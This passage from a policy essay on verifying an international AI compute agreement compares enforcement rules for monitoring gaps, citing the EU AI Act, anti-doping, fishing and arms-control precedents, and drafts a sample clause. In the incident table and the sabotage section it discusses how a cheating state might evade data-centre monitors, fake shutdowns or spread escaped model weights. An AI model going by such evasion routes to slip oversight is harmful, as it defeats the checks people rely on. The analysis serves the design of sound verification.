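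The parties would agree on the consequences in advance, and Daley suggests graduated ones, such as enhanced inspection or the suspension of reciprocal market access. These suit an unexplained gap better than a penalty such as the loss of chips, because the other side can reverse them if the operator turns out to be innocent. Daley does not list which breaches would be significant, or propose a rule for records destroyed by accident or for a state that refuses managed access.

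Daley also points out that outage patterns can reveal how reliable a country's computing is, so a duty to explain every fault would give a rival useful information. An agreement could limit this by requiring countries to report only the length of small outages and the number of chips affected. They would have to explain the cause only when an outage was long enough to hide a meaningful part of a forbidden run.

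Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, are more concerned with who makes the accusation. In June 2026 they reported lessons from a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, which covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. They argue that states tend not to request challenge inspections when a great power backs the violator, although they give no count of such cases. They propose that an anomaly in the computing data should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to accuse another.

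This would remove the need for American and Chinese consent to each inspection. It also resembles Goldschmidt's suggestion of a fixed deadline for access in Syria, since the automatic step is an inspection rather than a verdict. But a trigger that responds only to suspicious readings would miss the dark data centre, which sent none, so the rule would also have to treat missing readings as an anomaly.

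Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave open how sensitive the trigger should be, which matters a great deal. At the false-alarm rate in the simulated power tests by Kimpson and colleagues, a country with 200 sites would have

$$\frac{3}{2{,}000} \times 200 \times 365 \approx 110\ \text{false alarms a year},$$

more than five times the 20 challenge inspections a year that the two draft treaties allow in any one country. Inspectors would need to resolve most alarms by examining logs before anyone travelled. And an automatic trigger can send inspectors to the gate, but the agreement still needs a rule for the state that does not open it.

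Baker and colleagues also raise the possibility of a partial penalty when signs of a violation remain ambiguous after inspectors have asked questions and investigated. This would avoid the choice between full punishment and none. Because honest parties would sometimes face this penalty too, it would be fairer to describe it as a penalty for leaving inspectors unable to verify compliance than as a reduced sentence for probable cheating.

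### Fines under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act already imposes a binding rule of this kind on companies. Article 91 lets the European Commission request documents and information from providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. Article 92 lets the Commission conduct its own evaluation of a model if that information is insufficient, or to investigate large-scale risks. It can then request access to the model, including its source code.

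Article 101 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine a provider that does not supply requested information or access, or that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The maximum is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €40 billion could face a fine of up to €1.2 billion. The refusal is itself the offence, as it is for an athlete who refuses a drug test, so the Commission does not have to show that the model is dangerous or that the company was hiding anything.

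The Commission does have to find that the provider acted "intentionally or negligently". A company that lost its records in a flood despite sensible precautions should escape a fine, but one that kept no backups might be fined. Negligence would also be a useful category in a compute agreement, because many gaps in verification will be neither deliberate nor unavoidable. For example, an operator might connect both of its monitoring systems to the same power supply after inspectors had warned against it. The operator would not have intended the resulting outage but could have prevented it.

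The provider also gets a hearing before the Commission decides, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. States have no such appeal against the IAEA Board's findings under paragraph 19. The Commission has been able to fine these providers only since 2 August 2026, so it is too early to know what it will count as negligence or whether large fines make companies more open.

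The rule does not carry over directly to states, because the Commission has authority over the companies it fines. It can restrict a model's sale in the EU, and courts can enforce its decisions. Nobody has comparable authority over the United States or China. Each could refuse to pay, block a decision in the council or leave the agreement. A government also has no turnover to base a fine on, and the usual substitute, trade sanctions, hurts the countries that impose them. The Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A compute agreement could hardly do the same, because cheaters could easily hide violations in the exempt systems.

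It is also harder to decide who was negligent when several parties control a data centre. Baker and colleagues ask how inspectors would tell whether to blame the cloud provider or its customer, and whether a government had backed a company's violation. They suggest it is reasonable to expect a cloud provider or host government to discover violations sooner than an international inspector, and to report them. By the same reasoning, a government that reported an outage at once would deserve more trust than one that waited for inspectors to notice.

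A compute agreement could still use the European model indirectly, by requiring each government to fine its own operators for refusing access or neglecting their monitoring equipment. This would give companies a reason to maintain the equipment. It would do little against an outage that the government itself ordered, since it would be unlikely to fine the operator for obeying.

### The Paris Call and the UN appeal

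The political commitments of late 2026 are much less specific. On 9 November, several governments and AI companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the Paris Call. According to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), they agreed that "tangible and immediate results" were urgent in several areas, including verification. Developers promised to build mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". But the declaration has no clause on what happens if a developer refuses an evaluation, or if nobody can check that the shutdown mechanism works.

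The Dutch government lists nine countries as signatories. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) named only six, omitting Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but reported that the declaration was open to new signatories. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that neither the United States nor China signed, although the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak.

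The declaration's signatories recognized the value of classifying serious AI incidents in the same way and sharing information about them quickly. If they counted the loss of monitoring at a large data centre as an incident, they would start collecting the failure data that a future agreement needs, without having to agree on any penalty.

The UN Secretary-General's November appeal for a global framework does not propose a rule for failed verification either.

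### Whether the United States and China could accept such checks

The most basic objection is that neither country wants an agreement this intrusive. Scher and colleagues accept that, as of mid-2025, neither was worried enough about superintelligence to halt its development, but they reply that leaders who believed there was even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would find the political will. They may be right, but the proposal then depends on leaders changing their minds, which no verification rule can bring about. Daley makes a similar point about a milder agreement. A country that expects a lasting advantage from reaching some capability first has no reason to warn its rival, so monitoring is more plausible if both sides expect any lead to be short.

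Even governments that wanted a deal might fear that inspectors would learn too much. A single cluster may serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces, and its monitoring data could show how quickly a country can mobilize its computing and where the bottlenecks are. Daley describes a cycle in which fear of spying leads a government to restrict access, the restrictions leave more doubt about compliance, and critics demand more access. A harsh penalty for lost verifiability would make this cycle worse, because protecting its secrets would increase a state's risk of being penalized.

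Daley's partial solution is "filterability". The monitoring system would separate the answer to the compliance question from all other information, and let the inspected country check what the inspectors had collected and kept. Daley admits that it is still conjecture whether this can work against a hostile state.

Rival superpowers have accepted a permanent foreign presence at sensitive sites before. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recall that, under the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. But Scher and colleagues note that those inspectors could weigh and scan departing vehicles but could not enter the factory. Data-centre inspectors would probably need more access, because power and network readings from outside the building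 give only some clues about what the chips are doing.

Scher and colleagues would let military and intelligence data centres rely more on automated monitoring and have fewer visits by foreigners. This might make the agreement acceptable to armed forces, but Scher and colleagues recognize that other parties might consider it unfair. It would also leave inspectors with fewer independent sources of information at the sites where a government could most easily hide something, so an equipment fault there would create more doubt than the same fault at a commercial site.

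Opponents could also use outages to attack the agreement. During the test-ban debates, critics emphasized that a country might muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. The method was real, but how practical it was depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Daley expects opponents of AI monitoring to present every possible evasion in the same way, as proof that nobody can verify anything, and each unexplained outage would give them a real example.

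Daley proposes that experts from both sides test the monitoring systems before negotiating positions harden, and publish how uncertain the results are. The scientists who did this for the nuclear test ban took two decades, which is far too long for AI, so the tests would have to run in short cycles. Scher and colleagues also suggest, as one possible path, that the United States and China test their verification methods before the full agreement takes effect. If the two governments recorded every outage during such a trial, they could base the allowance for accidental gaps on measured failures, before either had accused the other of a violation.

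## Four versions of the rule, tried on the same incidents

Even with a well-measured allowance for accidents, the parties would have to agree on what happens when a gap exceeds it. At least four rules are possible, and each resembles one already used in sport or fishing. The comparison here is original analysis, based on five invented incidents, a sample clause that no government has proposed, and many assumed numbers.

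### The four versions

Version A is a strict rule under which any loss of verifiability is a violation, whatever the cause. It most closely resembles the rule against refusing a drug test. Article 2.3 of the World Anti-Doping Agency's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* makes it a violation to evade a test, or to refuse or fail to give a sample "without compelling justification" after an authorized person has notified the athlete. Officials do not have to show that the athlete took a banned substance. A failure to give a sample counts whether it was deliberate or negligent.

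Version A is harsher than this because it allows no justification. It resembles Article 2.1, under which an athlete whose sample contains a banned substance has committed a violation even without fault, and fault affects only the penalty. But officials applying Article 2.1 have a positive test, while inspectors applying version A would know only that a test was missing.

Version B is a three-strikes rule. Refusal is a violation at once, but other failures count only when they are repeated. The Code as a whole works roughly like this, since Article 2.4 sets a separate threshold of three missed tests or filing failures, in any combination, within twelve months. (A filing failure is a failure to tell testers properly where to find the athlete.)

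How well three strikes would work depends on what counts as one. With the accident rate assumed earlier, 0.08 site-wide gaps a year, the chance of three at the same site in one year is about

$$\frac{0.08^3}{6} \approx 0.000085,$$

or one in 12,000, so honest operators would have little to fear. If every small chip fault counted, a site with 170 of them a year would use up its three strikes in about a week. A cheater, meanwhile, gets two free gaps. That may be tolerable in sport, because testers can come back the next day and some drugs will still show up. Two free outages of nine days at a site with 10,000 chips would be enough for six forbidden training runs.

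Version C is a stop-and-restore rule. A loss creates a duty to stop or provide other monitoring, and the violation is to carry on without either. Fishing vessels in the European Union over 12 metres long carry a tracker that must send their position at least every two hours, according to the European Union's *EU Report on the implementation of IATTC Resolution C-23-11*. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1766* (2025), which has applied since 10 January 2026, sets out what happens when the tracker fails:

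- The master must report the position by other means at least every four hours. A master who misses a report must send it immediately or return to port.
- The vessel may not leave port again until the authorities confirm that the tracker is fully operational. They can make exceptions, mainly for repairs.
- If the authorities receive nothing for 12 hours, they alert the master. If this happens more than three times in a calendar year, they must check the device thoroughly and investigate whether someone tampered with it.

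So the crew can finish the trip but can't begin another one. The Isle of Man has a similar policy. *iVMS information on enforcement approach* (2023), from the island's fisheries department, DEFA, states explicitly that not reporting a known technical failure is an offence, but the failure itself is not.

Version D lets the other parties respond to a loss of verifiability as they choose, without finding anyone guilty. The EU regulation contains a mild example for vessels from outside the Union, whose masters must either send the missing position or leave EU waters until the tracker works. The coastal state does not have to show that they fished illegally. Paragraph 19 of the nuclear model agreement and the snapback of sanctions on Iran also allow action without proof of diversion. Under a compute agreement, other governments might stop selling chips to the party or cut off its access to their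 cloud services. Some governments might want to go further, but the fishing rule doesn't support that because it only lets a state close its own waters.

### Refused inspections under New START

The United States had to choose among similar options when Russia stopped admitting inspectors under New START, the 2010 treaty that limited both countries' long-range nuclear weapons. Each side could make 18 inspections a year. The two sides agreed to pause inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 the United States gave notice of a new inspection, and Russia declared all its facilities temporarily exempt, saying that American travel and visa restrictions kept Russian inspectors from conducting their own.

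*The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023) reports that in January 2023 the State Department found Russia in breach for refusing inspections and for failing to hold a meeting of the treaty's commission within the 45 days allowed. The department rejected Russia's claim to the exemption because the exemption was meant for specific conditions at specific facilities, and Russia had named none.

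Here the United States treated refusal itself as a breach, as versions A and B do. It did not accuse Russia of exceeding the warhead limits, according to DefenceTalk's *US says Russia not complying with last remaining nuclear treaty*, although Russia had last declared a total only one warhead below the limit of 1,550. The Swedish peace research institute SIPRI quotes the State Department as saying that resumed inspections would "remedy the noncompliance". In a later report, the United States still saw no significant activity above the limits as of July 2023, but warned that confidence would fall the longer inspections did not take place, according to Defence Blog's *U.S. State Dept says Russia has failed to create strategic imbalance*.

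The finding was more careful than the Security Council's finding of "material breach" by Iraq, because it kept the refusal separate from any claim about warheads. But it did not bring inspectors back. Three weeks later Russia suspended its participation, though it promised to keep to the limits. The United States then withheld its own data and, in June, its daily notifications, calling these countermeasures proportionate and reversible. The US Department of State's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) justifies them as a response to violations, so Washington made a finding before it acted. Under version D it could have acted without one. New START expired on 5 February 2026.

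### Challenge inspections that nobody requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a procedure for doubts about compliance when no violation has been found. Its *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* lets any party request a challenge inspection anywhere on another party's territory. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives at the border. It has both a right and a duty to make every reasonable effort to show that it complies, and it may protect secrets unrelated to the Convention.

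The treaty's Executive Council can stop an inspection only if a three-quarters majority decides within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in that decision. After the inspection, the Council reviews whether anyone broke the rules and whether the accuser abused the procedure. If the accuser did, the Council considers making it pay some of the cost.

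This procedure is strong on paper, but no state requested such an inspection between 1997, when the Convention entered into force, and July 2025, according to *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The OPCW has instead sent ad hoc missions to countries including Syria, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. States have also used a gentler step in Article IX, a request for clarification that the other government must answer within 10 days. France submitted one jointly with other countries in March 2026, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026).

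The disuse doesn't prove that challenge inspections are worthless, since states may prefer milder methods that work. But the alternative can also be harsher. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the American-led coalition should have requested an inspection instead of bombing Syria in April 2018. States also neglect to prepare for a procedure that goes unused. By May 2025, 51 of the 193 parties had not told the OPCW where its inspectors could enter the country, although the Convention requires them to. Stop-and-restore does not require an accusation, because the duty begins when the monitoring fails.

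### The five incidents

Each incident could happen to an honest party or conceal a violation. The calculations use the earlier figures for H100 chips and the proposed limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP.

1. Forty chips stop sending attestations for six hours. They could have performed about $3.5 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, or 0.03 per cent of a forbidden run.
2. A site with 10,000 chips goes dark for nine days, long enough for three forbidden runs.
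3. A government turns inspectors away from a military data centre with 2,000 chips, which could reach the limit in about two weeks. The inspectors had offered managed access.
4. A missile fired by another country destroys the monitoring equipment at a data centre but leaves most of the chips usable.
5. Inspectors find the weights of a deployed model, which the agreement confines to one building, on unmonitored servers elsewhere. Someone may have stolen them, or the party may have copied them deliberately.

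In the table, sanctions under version D do not formally count as an accusation, but they would harm an honest party in much the same way.

| Incident | Version | Who is wrongly accused | Who escapes | The training run or deployment meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 chips, six hours | A: strict | The honest operator | Nobody | Continues |
| | B: three strikes | Nobody, if small faults don't count as strikes | A cheater, but with very little computing | Continues |
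| | C: stop and restore | Nobody | A cheater, but with very little computing | Continues within an allowance |
| | D: free hand | Nobody formally, but a hostile government has a pretext for sanctions | Most cheaters, since few governments would react | Continues |
| Nine-day outage | A: strict | The honest operator | Nobody, but a cheater keeps the model | Continues, and a hidden run passes the limit by the third day |
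| | B: three strikes | Nobody | A cheater, up to twice a year | Continues, and a hidden run passes the limit by the third day |
| | C: stop and restore | Nobody who stops in time | A cheater who can fake a shutdown | Stops within hours or continues under inspectors' supervision |
| | D: free hand | Nobody formally, but an honest party may face sanctions | A cheater with powerful allies | Continues unless others can disable the chips |
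| Refusal at a military site | A: strict | Nobody, since the refusal is real | Nobody, but a cheater keeps the model | Continues |
| | B: three strikes | Nobody, since the refusal is real | Nobody, but a cheater keeps the model | Continues |
| | C: stop and restore | Nobody | A cheater who can fake a shutdown | Must stop, though the government may ignore this |
| | D: free hand | Nobody formally, but a state with only unrelated secrets may face sanctions | A cheater with powerful allies | Continues unless others can disable the chips |
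| Third-party attack | A: strict | The attacked state | The attacker | Continues on the surviving chips |
| | B: three strikes | Nobody, until a third attack | The attacker, and a state that exploits the damage | Continues on the surviving chips |
| | C: stop and restore | Nobody | The attacker, unless another rule covers it | Stops until inspectors can monitor it again |
| | D: free hand | Nobody formally, but the attacked state may face sanctions, even from its attacker | The attacker | Continues on the surviving chips |
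| Escaped weights | A: strict | The victim of a theft | The thief, if nobody can identify him | The copies keep running |
| | B: three strikes | Nobody | The thief, or a party that leaked its own model | The copies keep running |
| | C: stop and restore | Nobody | Anyone with another copy | Known copies stop, but others may run elsewhere |
| | D: free hand | Nobody formally, but an unwitting host may face sanctions | Anyone with another copy | Other governments can cut off the known servers at once |

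The rules differ most clearly on the nine-day outage. Under the strict and three-strikes rules, the parties argue afterwards about what the chips did, and a cheater can keep the model whatever the verdict. Daley notes more generally that discovering a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning. Under stop-and-restore, inspectors need to check only whether the chips were on, rather than what they computed, and can do so with a much cruder instrument, such as a sealed power meter outside the building.

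Stop-and-restore also makes a heavy penalty fairer, because only operators who carry on would face it, and an honest operator can avoid it by switching off. Under the strict rule, every accident would bring honest operators a penalty large enough to deter sabotage.

The rules differ less on the refusal at the military site. All except the free hand treat the government as a violator if it keeps running the chips without letting inspectors in. But under stop-and-restore, a government that really is protecting secrets can lawfully keep inspectors out as long as it leaves the chips off. Armed forces that depend on the chips will seldom choose that option.

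Stop-and-restore does worst with the escaped weights. Switching off the original servers would not retrieve the copies, and inspectors can never confirm that they have found them all. The free hand might be quicker, since a government could disconnect suspicious servers on its own network without waiting for anyone, but it would not retrieve the copies either.

### A sample clause

Stop-and-restore does best in three of the five incidents and no worse than the three-strikes rule in the case of the 40 chips. The draft below adds the refusal rule from version B and a limited form of version D that applies only after a finding.

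1. A party shall report any loss of monitoring within one hour of learning of it. Operators may not remove or repair a monitoring device without the inspectorate's approval, unless people are in immediate danger.
2. Chips may run without monitoring for up to 35,000 chip-hours at one site, and 350,000 across all of a party's sites, in any 12 months. Time that inspectors later account for does not count.
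3. Before an allowance runs out, the party shall either switch off the affected chips and let inspectors seal them, or admit inspectors for manual monitoring. During manual monitoring, inspectors shall read independent power and network meters at least every four hours and register fingerprints of saved files, so that they can re-run samples later. Manual monitoring may last 30 days.
4. If network monitoring fails where a controlled model is stored, the operator shall immediately limit outgoing data to 10 megabits a second. A party that learns of a controlled model on unmonitored servers in its territory shall disconnect them within 24 hours and preserve them for inspectors.
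5. Normal operation may resume when inspectors confirm that the monitoring works. They shall check within 72 hours of hearing that the party has repaired it. If they miss this deadline and data are arriving normally, the party may restart.
6. Within 30 days of regaining access, inspectors shall recount the chips, examine the logs and re-run a sample of the declared work. They shall list the sites and periods that they still cannot verify, without assigning fault. If a site has more than three losses above 1,000 chip-hours in a year, they shall examine its devices for tampering.
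7. It is a violation to run chips beyond the allowance without monitoring, to conceal a known loss, to tamper with monitoring, or to refuse access after an offer of managed access. A loss alone is neither a violation nor proof of forbidden computing, and it never justifies force.
8. An accused party has 10 days to answer, and may then present its case at a hearing before five independent experts. They shall decide within another 20 days whether a violation is more likely than not. Their decision stands unless three quarters of the council's eligible members reject it. The accuser and the accused may not vote. A hearing does not postpone the duty to switch off.
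9. If an outsider causes the loss, the duty to switch off still applies, but deadlines for access pause while inspectors cannot safely reach the site. The party shall name the site and the danger, and the inspectorate shall review both every 30 days. The party may move its chips under seal to a monitored site. A party that attacks monitoring equipment commits a violation and may not vote on the loss it caused.
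10. After a finding of violation, other parties may suspend chip exports and cloud services to the violator. They shall end these measures when it remedies the violation.

The allowance of 35,000 chip-hours corresponds to

$$35{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 4 \times 10^{14} \approx 5 \times 10^{22}\ \text{FLOP},$$

half the limit on further training in Scher and colleagues' draft. A site with $N$ affected chips therefore has $35{,}000/N$ hours before it must act. That gives 40 chips about 36 days, 1,000 chips a day and a half, and 10,000 chips three and a half hours. A site with 100,000 chips would have only 21 minutes, so in practice it would need an automatic switch or inspectors who live nearby.

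The party-wide limit exists because a government could spread one run over many sites. Twenty full site allowances would total $10^{24}$ FLOP, and the party-wide limit is half that. At the earlier illustrative rate of 4,100 unmonitored chip-hours a year for every 100,000 chips, a country with five million chips would accidentally leave about 205,000 chip-hours unmonitored each year, which is still within the limit.

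Under this clause, the dark data centre would have had to switch off or admit inspectors midway through its first day. At most about a sixtieth of the original $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP would have remained in doubt. The operator could instead have kept about 160 chips running for all nine days within the allowance, perhaps enough for a hospital's most important systems.

The limit on outgoing data works similarly for a model's weights. At 10 megabits a second, copying a one-terabyte file takes more than nine days instead of 13 minutes. Text needs so little capacity that the site could still serve a few thousand users at once.

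The weakest part is paragraph 3. Inspectors must be able to tell that the chips are off, but a government controls its own power grid and can falsify the records, so inspectors would need their own sealed meter with a separate battery. Manual monitoring is weaker still, because at a busy site it depends on re-running the declared work later. The 30-day limit keeps a party from using manual monitoring as a permanent substitute.

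### Whether a rival could sabotage the monitoring

Under the strict rule, one successful cyberattack would turn an honest country into a violator. The sample clause removes most of the reason to frame a party this way, because a loss of verifiability doesn't lead to a verdict. But if monitoring failures force data centres to close, the clause tempts rivals to slow a country's AI work by attacking the monitors, which may be easier than attacking the chips.

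Manual monitoring limits the damage if inspectors are close by, so an attack sets the victim back hours instead of weeks. A ban on interference also has precedent. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten arms-control clauses that forbid interference with the other side's satellites and similar national means of verification, all of them in bilateral treaties. But the ban will deter little if nobody can identify the hacker. That requires specialists, whom an inspectorate may struggle to hire. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put inspectors' pay at international agencies at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at the leading AI companies.

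A government could also attack its own monitors and blame a foreigner, so the third-party track changes who gets the blame but not whether the chips stop. If the excuse let the chips run, cheaters would claim it. EU fishing law has a comparable rule for a second tracking system, which broadcasts a ship's position to other vessels. The master may switch it off if the crew's safety is in imminent danger, but must report this and switch it back on as soon as the danger has passed.

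This is hard on the victim when the danger lasts for months, because an attacker could keep a large data centre idle just by making it too dangerous to inspect. Moving the chips under seal to a safer site would help, but building the new site might take longer than the war. The parties would have to accept the idle data centre or let a country under attack compute without supervision, and a rival that is also fighting in the war will not agree to unsupervised computing.

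Framing a party is easier with escaped weights, because a thief could put the stolen model on servers in the country it was stolen from and tip off the inspectors. Paragraph 4 therefore requires the party to disconnect and preserve the servers but does not treat their discovery as a violation.

### Whether the pause would cost too much

If renting an H100 costs about $2 an hour, nine idle days at the 10,000-chip site would cost

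$$10{,}000 \times 216 \times \$2 \approx \$4.3\ \text{million}.$$

Most accidents should be shorter. At the accident rate assumed earlier, a country with 200 such sites would have about 16 site-wide gaps a year. If each took a day to repair, the country would lose 16 of its 73,000 site-days, or 0.02 per cent of its computing. A training run can also resume from its last saved state, so a pause only delays the work.

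The rental price leaves out some of the most important losses. A company whose service fails may lose its customers, and a government in a close race may value a lost week far above the rent. Opponents would also have a fair complaint when the inspectors' own equipment caused the shutdown. Compensation for one nine-day closure would use up almost 5 per cent of a budget the size of the OPCW's, €83 million a year. Installing a second monitoring channel with its own power supply would be cheaper.

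Critical services need more than a small reserve of chips. Operators could arrange in advance to move these services to another monitored site, as they already do for ordinary outages. A country with only one large data centre could not do this, so the pause would harm small countries most. For them, the agreement might pay for permanent on-site inspectors from the common budget.

### Whether a powerful state could block the rule

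The duty to switch off applies without a vote, so a powerful state has no decision to veto. A finding of a violation stands unless the council votes to stop it, which is the reverse of how most international bodies work. The clause takes this procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which applies it only to inspections. It would work even in a council made up of the United States and China, because neither could vote in a dispute between them and the experts' decision would stand.

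That may be why neither government would sign it. New START had no neutral judge, and each side decided for itself whether the other had complied. They might accept the automatic shutdown and the hearing but treat the experts' decision as advice. They would then lose an authoritative verdict, but the shutdown would still stop a hidden run.

A powerful state can also obstruct the inspectorate without a vote. On 23 November 2026 the OPCW's new head told its members that it was missing a quarter of its annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid (Deutsch 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*). The OPCW may have to pause the destruction of banned munitions in Syria. A compute inspectorate that has to send people within hours could not operate for long with such a shortfall. The parties could pay into a reserve a year in advance, and issue visas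 and flight clearances when the agreement takes effect instead of after the first outage.

The state might also leave its chips running. Inspectors could then prove a violation from a power meter, which is easier than proving a secret training run. The other parties could suspend chip sales, but sanctions would have limited effect on a country that makes its own chips. A reversible penalty also doesn't necessarily produce cooperation. The OPCW suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021 and restored them in July 2026, as Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) reports, but by then the government it had penalized was gone. Against a great power, the clause would mainly give the other side an early and fairly reliable warning, perhaps within a day, that the limit may no longer hold.
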